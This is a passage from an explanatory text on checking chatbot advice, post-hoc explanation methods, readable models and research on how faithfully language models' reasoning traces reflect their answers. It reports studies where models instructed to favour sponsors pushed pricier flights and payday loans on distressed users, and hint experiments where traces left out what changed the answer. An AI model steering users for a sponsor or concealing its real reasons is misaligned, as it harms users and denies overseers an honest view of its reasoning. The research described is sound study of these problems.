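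He should then give the chatbot these criteria and ask it to compare several books in a table before it recommends one. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested a similar request on 12 language models. They told the models to favour certain airlines and had them help a user choose between two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $700.

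| What the user added to the question | Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight | Two older OpenAI models recommended it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| A request to pick the cheapest acceptable flight and not discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| A request for a neutral table, then the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0% |

The request for a table worked on almost every model, though one small IBM model still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time. The table may not account for most of this effect, because asking for the cheapest acceptable flight worked nearly as well without one, and nobody tested a table without that criterion. A shopper who asks for a table without saying what matters to him may therefore get less protection than these figures suggest.

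The experiment was also easier than choosing a book, because the model was given both flights and price alone determined which was better. The man's table will contain only the books the chatbot lists, and some entries may be wrong. He should check the essential entries for the top two or three books, for example by looking at sample pages on the publishers' websites.

Maier and colleagues describe an exception that matters more than flights or books. In another test, they told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small, expensive loans, to a user in financial distress. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials, and the other ten in 958 of 1,000. The researchers argue that better-informed users and price comparisons would not solve this, because someone in that position can't shop around. They did not test the table request here, but a table might not help much if it compared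 only payday loans. The user would do better to ask a debt adviser, who could suggest something other than a loan.

### Change one detail

The man can learn more about what drives the recommendation by changing one detail of his question. If he says that he knows calculus, the chatbot should recommend different books. If it doesn't, it may not be using his criteria. Other details, such as his salary when he has already set a price limit, should make no difference. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the user had $500 and in 88% to 93% when the user had $200,000.

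He can also test whether a famous title or author is influencing the ranking by copying the facts from the table into a new chat, replacing the names with letters and asking which book fits his criteria best.

Chatbots often change their answers even when the question stays the same, so he has to ask each version several times, in a new chat each time. Suppose he asks two versions five times each, and one book comes up in five of the ten answers. If all five are answers to the same version, the detail probably matters, since chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If the split is three to two, he has learned almost nothing.

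A ranking that stays the same can still be unfair. If the chatbot always favoured a particular publisher, changing the man's salary wouldn't reveal it.

### Look for options outside the list

The man needs other sources to find out what the chatbot left out. He could look at the reading list of an introductory university course or ask a librarian, then compare any new books with the old ones using the same criteria.

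Asking another chatbot is also more useful here than it was for checking a fact, because the man wants books he hasn't heard of and gains most when the two chatbots recommend different ones. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini cited no websites in common in 77% of comparisons. Even repeating a question to ChatGPT three times raised the average number of websites it cited from 2.7 to 5.6.

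How long he should keep looking depends on how much he would lose by choosing poorly. Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that a better book exists that would save him ten hours of struggle, and a 50% chance that he would find it in half an hour if it does. The search would save him 0.2 × 0.5 × 600 = 60 minutes on average, twice as long as it takes. If he finds nothing better, a second half-hour is less likely to turn up a better book, and he can reasonably buy the one he has and start reading.

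## Explanations computed from a model, and models simple enough to read

When the man changed one detail of his question to see whether the chatbot would name a different book, he was testing by hand what its recommendation depended on. A program can run such tests on a classifier thousands of times and turn the results into a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of an output that a system generates afterwards. The common methods answer different questions:

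| Method | Question it answers | Answer for a flagged chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much did each feature add to the score? | The shadow on the lung added twice as much as the hospital's marker |
| Local surrogate model | What simple formula gives similar scores on similar images? | Start at 0.15, then add 0.40 for a shadow and 0.20 for a marker |
| Heat map | Which pixels is the score sensitive to? | Those around the shadow and the marker |
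| Counterfactual explanation | What small change would have altered the result? | Without the marker, the program wouldn't have flagged the image |

All four answers can be right about the same image, but a radiologist who saw only the first might think the marker hardly mattered. She also needs to know how *faithful* the explanation is, meaning how accurately it describes what determined the output. Some developers avoid this problem by building models simple enough for people to read.

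### Dividing a score among the features

Suppose the program scores X-rays for pneumonia between 0 and 1 and flags those that score at least 0.55. Two features affect the score. One is a shadow on the lung, and the other is a metal marker that only one hospital uses, which the program has learned to use as a shortcut.

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| No shadow | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Shadow | 0.50 | 0.80 |

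An X-ray with both features scores 0.80, which is 0.60 more than an X-ray with neither. *Feature attribution* divides this 0.60 between the two features, but the split depends on which comes first. If the shadow comes first, it adds 0.30 and the marker adds 0.30. If the marker comes first, it adds 0.10 and the shadow adds 0.50. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, is a feature's average contribution over all orders. The shadow gets (0.30 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.40, and the marker gets (0.30 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.20.

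For a feature *i* in a set *F* of features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other features. |S| is the number of features in *S*, and *f*(*S*) is the score when only those features are present. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, this share is always one half.

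Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values. They proved that, for a given way of representing absent features, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the shares add up to the model's output, absent features get nothing, and a feature's share can't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination.

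But the shares don't show how much the score depends on the two features appearing together, which the radiologist would want to know. The shadow alone adds 0.30 and the marker alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.60. The extra 0.20 is an *interaction*, and the Shapley formula gives half of it to each feature. A second program that scored the image 0.60 with only the shadow and 0.40 with only the marker would have no interaction and exactly the same shares. If someone covered the marker, the first program's score would drop to 0.50 and it would no longer flag the image, while the second program still would.

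The shares also depend on what "absent" means, because most models can't run with part of their input missing. SHAP fills the gaps with typical values from a comparison group, which someone has to choose. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to the score for each year of a patient's age. For a 70-year-old, age contributes 0.20 if the comparison group's average age is 50, but nothing if it is 70.

Thirty features have over a billion combinations, so programs usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. Many also treat the features as independent to simplify the calculation. They may then run the model on combinations that never occur, such as one hospital's marker on an image from another hospital's machine. The model's outputs for those combinations may have little bearing on real patients.

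### Imitating the model near one case

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains an output by fitting a *local surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the original on similar inputs. It makes altered copies of the input, removing words from a text or replacing patches of an image with the average of their surroundings. It then runs the original model on each copy and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the input.

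When all four X-ray scores count equally, the best formula starts at 0.15 and adds 0.40 for the shadow and 0.20 for the marker, which gives the flagged X-ray 0.75 instead of 0.80. If the original image counts twice as much as each copy missing one feature, and four times as much as the copy missing both, the shadow adds about 0.43 and the marker about 0.23.

LIME's designers chose its weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee worked out weights that produce Shapley values. Their weights force the formula to match the model's output exactly for the original and for the copy with no features. In the X-ray example, that formula starts at 0.20 and scores each of the other two X-rays 0.10 too high.

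An imitation can also match a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS's scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The scores could still be unfair, but ProPublica's model couldn't show which inputs had produced them. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

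She also argues that if an explanation model is wrong 10% of the time, nobody can trust its explanations. That seems too strict, since a 10% error rate may be tolerable when little is at stake. But a user would need a way to measure that rate, and an explanation model that matches 90% of the original model's outputs could be wrong about the reasons much more often.

### Heat maps that barely change

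A heat map colours the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier. The simplest kind shows the *gradient*, which is how much the classifier's score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Other methods modify this calculation to produce clearer pictures.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the map each time. This destroyed everything the network had learned, so a faithful map should have changed completely.

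When all the weights were random, plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which highlights broader regions. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same. In other cases, the numbers showing whether a pixel counted for or against the answer changed, but people could still make out the bird from the original photograph.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images. The networks memorized over 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images. When one of these networks was given a handwritten zero, Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit. Methods that failed the tests produced maps much like those of an edge detector, which outlines objects without having learned anything. On an X-ray, such a map might trace the lung neatly and convince a radiologist that the AI had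 examined it.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the methods in the original experiments fully passed these tests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that some of the failing methods had done very well on other measures of quality. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts the tests to programs that locate objects in a picture, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the first test on a newer image classifier designed to be easier to interpret. Randomizing that classifier's weights changed its maps considerably, as it should.

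A map that passes the test depends on the model, but it may not tell users what they need to know. In Rudin's example, the map of evidence that a photograph of a husky shows a "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps show which parts of the photograph the network used, but not how it used them. Likewise, a map that highlights the shadow and the marker doesn't show that the marker adds three times as much when there is a shadow.

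### The smallest change that alters the result

A program produces a counterfactual explanation by searching for an altered input *x*′ that changes the result to the desired one and has the smallest distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) from the original input *x*. It can do this by running the model repeatedly, without examining the model's weights.

The flagged X-ray has at least two counterfactuals. It would have scored 0.30 without the shadow and 0.50 without the marker, so removing either would have cancelled the flag. The radiologist can learn more about the program's fault from the second counterfactual than from the marker's share of 0.20. But an automatic search might not find it, because the smallest change that cancels a flag is often many pixel adjustments too faint to see.

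Which change is "smallest" also depends on how someone measures distance. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income minus twice her debts is at least $35,000. An applicant earns $40,000 and owes $5,000, which leaves her at $30,000. She would have got the loan if she had earned $5,000 more, owed $2,500 less, or earned $3,000 more and owed $1,000 less. Owing $2,500 less is the smallest of these changes in dollars. But suppose the bank divides each change by how much applicants typically differ, say $20,000 in income and $4,000 in debt. Earning $5,000 more then counts as a change of 0.25 and owing $2,500 less as 0.63, so the bank would tell her to earn more.

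Neither measure shows which change would be easiest for her. Rudin points out that the bank would have to know how hard each change would be for her, which is difficult to find out and may shift once she starts trying. Huang and Grote note that the search may also treat features as unrelated when they aren't. If a higher income also increased her savings, and the bank counted those, a smaller raise might be enough.

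Because many counterfactuals can be true at once, the bank can choose the one that suits it. Huang and Grote, citing Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, call this *explanation hacking*. The bank could mention her income and leave out that a man with the same finances would have got the loan. Checking each forbidden characteristic separately might not reveal such discrimination, since a decision can depend on two of them together. With ten such characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

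The same methods can explain why one item ranked above another. In the earlier example, where a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, predicted replies put the angry post 0.675 ahead of the neighbour's photo, and predicted likes put it 0.25 behind. The photo would have ranked first if the angry post's predicted chance of a reply had been below about 1.4% instead of 3%. This explains the final step exactly, but it doesn't explain why the feed's model predicted 3%.

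### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read instead of black boxes with explanations attached. A readable model needs no separate explanation, because its users can follow the calculation itself. This scoring table from *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) estimates the chance that a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend within two years:

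| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under at the current charge | 1 |
| Four or more earlier misdemeanour charges | 1 |
| Any charge within the last three years | 1 |

The chance is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2 − score)), which gives 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three.

A program called RiskSLIM used court records to choose the table's rows and points, although the table looks like a rule of thumb. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) explains that the program searches for small whole-number points that fit the records well and penalizes each extra row. For records from Kentucky, the same method produced a table based only on the number of earlier arrests, so a readable model still needs testing wherever people want to use it.

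A judge can see at once that a defendant with two points, one of them for age, would drop from 50% to 27% if he were 32 instead of 31. If she thinks this absurd, she can say so in court. She can also see what the table leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and many judges may not know that they have to take it into account themselves.

If the blood-clot warning had come from a readable score, the doctor could have checked whether it counted her patient's surgery. CHADS₂, for example, estimates the risk of a stroke by giving points for heart failure, high blood pressure, age, diabetes and an earlier stroke. A doctor who knows something else about her patient can tell that the score hasn't already counted it directly.

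Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. For the three-row table, the figure is 3%.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predicted arrests in Broward County about as well as COMPAS. But she also says experts designed COMPAS by hand and that people could probably read it if its owner published it. The comparison is a good argument against paying for a secret tool, but it doesn't show that three rules can match a neural network.

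The organizers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked for black boxes with explanations, but Rudin reports that readable models predicted defaults just as well, and one of them won a prize. It was an *additive model*. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) explains that such a model calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up. A user can plot each contribution as a curve and see, for instance, how the risk changes with income.

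Rudin suspects that such models exist in many fields. When data are limited, many different models are often almost equally accurate, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is readable. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model does equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how well readable models perform on the same task. This requirement seems hard to object to, because without that comparison a buyer can't know what the black box adds.

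### When readable models lose accuracy

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, takes nearly the opposite view, that the most accurate models tend to be the least readable. How far readable models fall behind depends largely on the data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven spreadsheet-style datasets, using a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. The better of two traditional readable models scored 0.015 to 0.042 below the best black box on five datasets, and 0.098 and 0.190 below it on the other two.

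The choice of readable model can matter even more. On one dataset, a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as a scoring table does, scored 0.476. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, scored 0.844, and the best black box scored 0.942. Someone who tried only the logistic regression would have greatly overestimated how much performance they would lose by using a readable model.

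Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes one study in which readable models were somewhat less accurate on 16 drug-research tasks, and another, on policy decisions, that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models short took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that readable models take more work, but thinks the work is worth doing to avoid a flawed decision.

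Whether people can read a model depends on its size as well as its type. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, note that a decision tree with a thousand branching points is arguably no easier to understand than a black box. A hospital should therefore ask how large a model is and whether its staff can follow it in the time they have. It might reasonably accept a readable model that makes two more errors in every 100 cases than a less readable one, if the readability helped staff correct more than two.

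Images are harder because no single pixel means anything. Rudin acknowledges that the choice of algorithm matters for them, but describes networks whose reasoning people can partly follow. These networks compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, and might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network calculates its answer from these similarities, so they are not a guess made afterwards about how it worked. In the early tests Rudin describes, these networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. Still, a radiologist who learned that a spot resembled a known tumour might not know why the network matched them.

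Nobody has built a readable substitute for a language model. A scoring table works because someone can list a few meaningful features in advance, but the councillor's chatbot has to summarize any report in hundreds of words that depend on one another.

People can sometimes limit the language model to one part of the task. The man could have the chatbot fill in his table of statistics books, then score them himself, giving a book two points if it assumes no calculus and one if it includes answers to its exercises. He would know exactly why the top book won, though he would still have to check the chatbot's entries.

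### Faithful to the model, but not necessarily to the world

Suppose the radiologist has a reliable program and a perfectly faithful explanation of it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that she still couldn't conclude from these alone how the disease works. Reliability tests compare the program's predictions with what happened to patients, and faithfulness tests compare the explanation with the program. Neither examines how the disease produces what appears on the X-ray. Oh and Jin accept that reliability can justify believing a prediction, but they object to treating an explanation of a model as a discovery about the world.

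In the X-ray example, the shares of 0.40 and 0.20 correctly divide the program's score. The marker can also predict pneumonia, as it did in the earlier example of two hospitals. But staff could move the marker to a different patient without making anyone ill. The two numbers don't show that the disease can cause the shadow but not the marker, so the radiologist has to rely on what she knows about lungs and hospitals.

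Oh and Jin describe a real example from DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Heat maps highlighted the left and right markers, among other things. When the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative images, the scores changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This showed that the networks did use the markers, as the heat maps had indicated. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

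Testing at other hospitals wouldn't always reveal the problem. Suppose staff at every hospital position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A program that relies on the position and one that relies on the lungs could then make the same predictions for every patient. To tell the programs apart, researchers would need a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They would know to look for a ward that positions everyone the same way only if they already suspected that positioning mattered. A faithful explanation could raise that suspicion, but it couldn't confirm that positioning was irrelevant to the disease.

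A program that was right about every possible patient might still reach its answers in a way that has nothing in common with the disease, so Oh and Jin's argument doesn't depend on the program making mistakes. They allow explanations to suggest hypotheses, provided that people assess those hypotheses with other evidence.

Readable models have the same limitation. Rudin says a variable's importance in a reoffending model doesn't show that it causes crime, so the point added for being 31 or under isn't evidence that youth itself makes people reoffend.

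This matters less to a radiologist who recognizes the marker than to a researcher looking for unknown signs of disease. A faint pattern that the explanation pointed to, and that no radiologist had noticed, might be an early sign of pneumonia or just a trace left by one hospital's X-ray machine. The researcher could start by imaging patients from both hospitals on the same machine and checking whether the pattern still appeared only in those who were ill.

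## The reasoning a language model shows, and readings of its internals

Nobody can read a language model like a scoring table, but it can write text that looks like reasons. Many models write out steps before they answer, and almost any chatbot will explain an answer on request. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent research papers using such written steps also treat them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 out of 42 did. Whether this is justified depends on the kind of text and how closely it matches the process that produced the answer.

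### Trace, summary and explanation

Suppose the man who wants to learn statistics mentions that a friend who teaches the subject likes Book A, and the chatbot recommends Book A. He might see any of these accounts of why (the wording is invented):

| Text | When it appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Before the answer | "His friend likes A. B has more exercises, but A should be fine. Go with A." |
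| Reasoning summary | Alongside the trace or instead of it | "Compared two introductory books on level and exercises." |
| After-the-fact explanation | After the answer, on request | "I chose A because it explains ideas clearly." |

The *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought (CoT), can affect the answer because whatever the model writes there becomes input for the text that follows. A *reasoning summary* shortens the trace and can have the same faults as any other summary. For example, the one in the table leaves out the friend. An *after-the-fact explanation* is the model's answer to a new question, and the model can write a fluent one regardless of what led it to choose the book.

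ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini normally show users a summary of the model's reasoning, if they show any. People who run an *open-weight* model, whose weights are published, can read the whole reasoning trace. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two reasons why developers withhold raw traces: competitors could use them to train their own models, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer omits. These reasons are legitimate, but withholding the traces means that most users never see the text that researchers test for faithfulness.

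### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they create cases where they know one of the causes. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention the hint.

Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of its traces and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length doesn't show that a trace is complete. These rates are low but may still be an improvement, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason mentioned such cues significantly more often than other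 models did.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. One hint only changed the order of the options, so it added no text that a trace could mention. With the other five, models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each trace gave the hint as a reason for the answer.

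| What the hint claimed | Cases in which it changed the answer | Traces that gave it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from an answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

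The models' scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size did not predict them well. Two models with 32 billion weights scored 81.0% and 56.3%. Ordinary users often tell a chatbot what an expert thinks or remind it of what it said before. Unfortunately, the traces mentioned these influences least often.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge may have applied a broader standard. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that traces have become more faithful.

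### The same traces, three different scores

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how much the standard matters by scoring the same 10,276 traces in three ways:

- A search for set phrases, such as "the professor suggested", counted 74.4% as faithful.
- The same search, followed by a vote of three language models on the traces without a match, counted 82.6%.
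- Claude Sonnet 4, which looked for evidence that the hint was a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%.

The disagreement was greatest for the professor hint, where the search with the vote counted 97.3% of traces as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. In 883 cases, only the search with the vote counted the trace as faithful, and in 2 cases only Claude did. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of the professor-hint cases, hardly more than the 53.7% expected by chance given how often each counted a trace as faithful. The methods can disagree when a trace notes the professor's opinion, then argues for the same option on scientific grounds. A phrase search counts that trace as faithful because it mentions the professor, but a judge assessing whether the answer depended on the professor may not.

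The choice of method also changed which model looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the method that combined a search with a vote, and seventh when Claude was the judge. Young compared the automated methods with each other instead of with human judgements, so the results don't show which one is right. A claim that a model is "70% faithful" therefore means little without the method used to measure it, and readers can't compare it with a figure from a study that used a different method.

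### What gets from the trace into the answer

Users who see only the final answer learn even less about a hint's influence. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and answers of the same 12 models for keywords related to the hint. Among 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted answer, the keywords appeared only in the trace in 55.4%, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 hinted answers contained a keyword, although 93% of its traces did.

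These figures are rough. The keywords include ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which a long trace might well contain for other reasons. An answer to a multiple-choice question can also be a single letter, which leaves no room to mention the hint. The gap shows how little the models' answers revealed about the hint, but it doesn't show that the models were hiding it.

The man can find out without seeing the trace whether the remark about his friend mattered. He can change that one detail, as he did with his other criteria, and see whether the chatbot still recommends Book A.

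### Incomplete is not the same as false

A trace that leaves out a hint may still be accurate about everything else. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of values, so putting it into sentences inevitably loses something. When they applied other measures of faithfulness to traces that had failed the hint test, many passed, and in some models more than half did.

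This is a fair criticism of the test, but some omissions matter more than others. If the chatbot would not have chosen Book A without the friend's opinion, the trace could describe the book's exercises accurately and still mislead the man about the reason for the choice. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* explains how this can happen. A model makes many small choices as it writes, and a hint can nudge them in one direction while every step remains plausible, so someone who checks the trace for logical errors may find none.

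The usual hint test also excludes cases in which the model keeps its original answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept a correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many models often failed to mention the cue in these cases too. Leaving out a cue that had no effect is hardly unfaithful, but a reader can't tell from the omission whether the model considered the cue and rejected it.

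### When a model has to write out the steps

The most optimistic evidence about traces comes from *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The paper points out that the usual hints are simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. A hint that takes several steps to work out should leave more evidence in the trace.

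To test this, the researchers gave three models mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are much harder to guess than multiple-choice questions. They used only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without help, then added one of 131 clues. Some clues gave the answer directly, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

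The results depended on what counted as faithful. Under a strict definition, the model had to write in the trace that it had used a clue, and many traces failed, even with complex clues. Under a relaxed definition, a trace also passed if it included every major step in working out the clue. The researchers examined 21,272 traces with clues too complex for the models to use without writing out their reasoning, and found three that plausibly failed the relaxed definition.

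In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". According to the trace, the model saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and it then added 7 to get 23. The trace accurately describes the calculation but gives a false account of where it came from.

METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read each trace and judge whether a clue had been used, without seeing the clue. It detected 99.3% of the traces in which a clue was used and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. As with mammograms, the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate. If a clue was used in 100 of 10,000 traces, the detector would flag 99 of those and 376 of the rest, so about one flag in five would be correct. The detector would still be very useful to someone who could examine 475 traces but not 10,000.

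METR needed an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and it acknowledges that the prompt may have made them mention the clues more often. The tests also used models from 2025. As models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning, fewer tasks will require them to show their steps.

The distinction still helps in deciding which traces to read closely. A chatbot can name a statistics book without writing anything first, so its trace could easily leave out what determined its choice. If the councillor asks what the flood wall would cost over 30 years, including repairs and interest, the chatbot is more likely to need to write out the arithmetic, and she can check each line.

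### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Another way to test a trace is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces short after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They used only traces in which the reasoning had improved the model's performance. In most of them, the model went from no firm answer to its final one within a single sentence, often near the middle of the trace. Gemma 4 often reached its final answer after only 13% to 23% of the text.

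They then changed numbers in traces that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had written for competition mathematics. In the "before" condition, they cut each trace off at the point where the answer settled and changed numbers in what remained. In the "after" condition, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after that point.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survived changes before that point | Answer survived changes after it |
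|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier steps clearly mattered. The later ones had some effect too, since changing half the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. Scalena and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate their finding when they conclude that later steps have little or no influence, even when the model seems to be checking or doubting its answer. A later step can also be a real check without changing the answer, because checking a correct answer normally leaves it the same. But a reader shouldn't take a long passage of doubt near the end as evidence that the model was still undecided.

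Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models. On school mathematics problems, this changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 87.5% of the time, but GPT-5.4's only 8.8% of the time. A model with a low figure may still need to write out its reasoning. Removing a sentence changed Kimi-K2.5's answers only 1.4% of the time, yet it got 96% of the problems right with written steps and 2% without them.

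Basu and Chakraborty call steps "decorative" if removing them has little effect and writing them doesn't improve accuracy. But a model may still have used a step that it could do without. If three sentences each give a good reason to think a film review is negative, removing any one leaves two, so the answer stays the same even if the model used all three. The model may also work out a missing step from the sentences around it.

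No one test can detect every way in which a trace can mislead. Davies and Bearman distinguish three of them:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification. Hint tests can reveal this.
- The model needs to write something in order to compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Removing or changing steps can reveal this.
- The exact wording carries information that a human reader can't see. Researchers test for this by rewording the trace and checking whether the model does worse.

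None of these tests shows whether the answer is right. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compared the earlier steps a model relied on with those its text logically required. When the two matched poorly, the model tended to be less certain of its answer, but the mismatch was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct.

### How a model added 36 and 59

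Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95 but gave a wrong explanation of how it got there. When researchers asked, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report finding a different method inside the model. Two lines of computation ran in parallel. One estimated the approximate sum, while the other worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5, and the model doesn't have to carry anything.

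The explanation describes a correct method and leads to the right answer, so nothing in it would make a reader suspicious. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe the school method, and learned to do addition separately during training. It gave this explanation after it had answered. If it had written out the carrying first, those steps would have been part of its input and might well have affected the answer.

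The error is harmless here because anyone can check the sum. It would matter more if the councillor asked her chatbot why its summary had left out the 40 houses downstream. The chatbot might reply that the engineers considered the effect minor. That would be weak evidence about why it left the houses out, but she can check in the report whether the engineers did consider the effect minor.

### Reading a model's internals

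To find the two lines of computation, the researchers had to break the model's internal activity into *features*, which here means patterns of activity that each tend to occur with something recognizable, such as numbers ending in 6. (In the previous section, features were properties of the input, such as a shadow on an X-ray.) They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using these patterns, then labelled each pattern by looking at the texts in which it was active.

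*Circuit tracing* maps which features influenced which others as a model produced a particular answer. Researchers can test the resulting diagram on the original model. If the diagram indicates that a feature for "ends in 5" helped produce the answer 95, suppressing that feature should make 95 less likely. If it does, that is good evidence that the feature affects the answer.

Much of the diagram still depends on interpretation. A person chooses each label, and a feature labelled "ends in 5" might also respond to things nobody looked for. The second network imitates the model imperfectly, so it can miss part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

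A *probe* is a simpler tool, a small program that learns to predict one thing from a model's internal activity. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognize when a model had settled on its final answer, and checked them against the results of cutting the reasoning traces short. On one set of mathematics problems, the probe for gpt-oss-20b fired at the right sentence or within the next two in 92% of traces, compared with 62% for the Gemma 4 probe. Stopping a model when the probe fired could shorten the trace by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. This use of probes is well tested, but it doesn't show why the model settled on an answer.

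Researchers have also tried to get models to put their internal activity into words. In *Patchscopes* (2024), Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied internal values from one run of a model into another run and prompted the model to describe them. The description is much easier to read than a list of numbers, but it is also model output and could be wrong.

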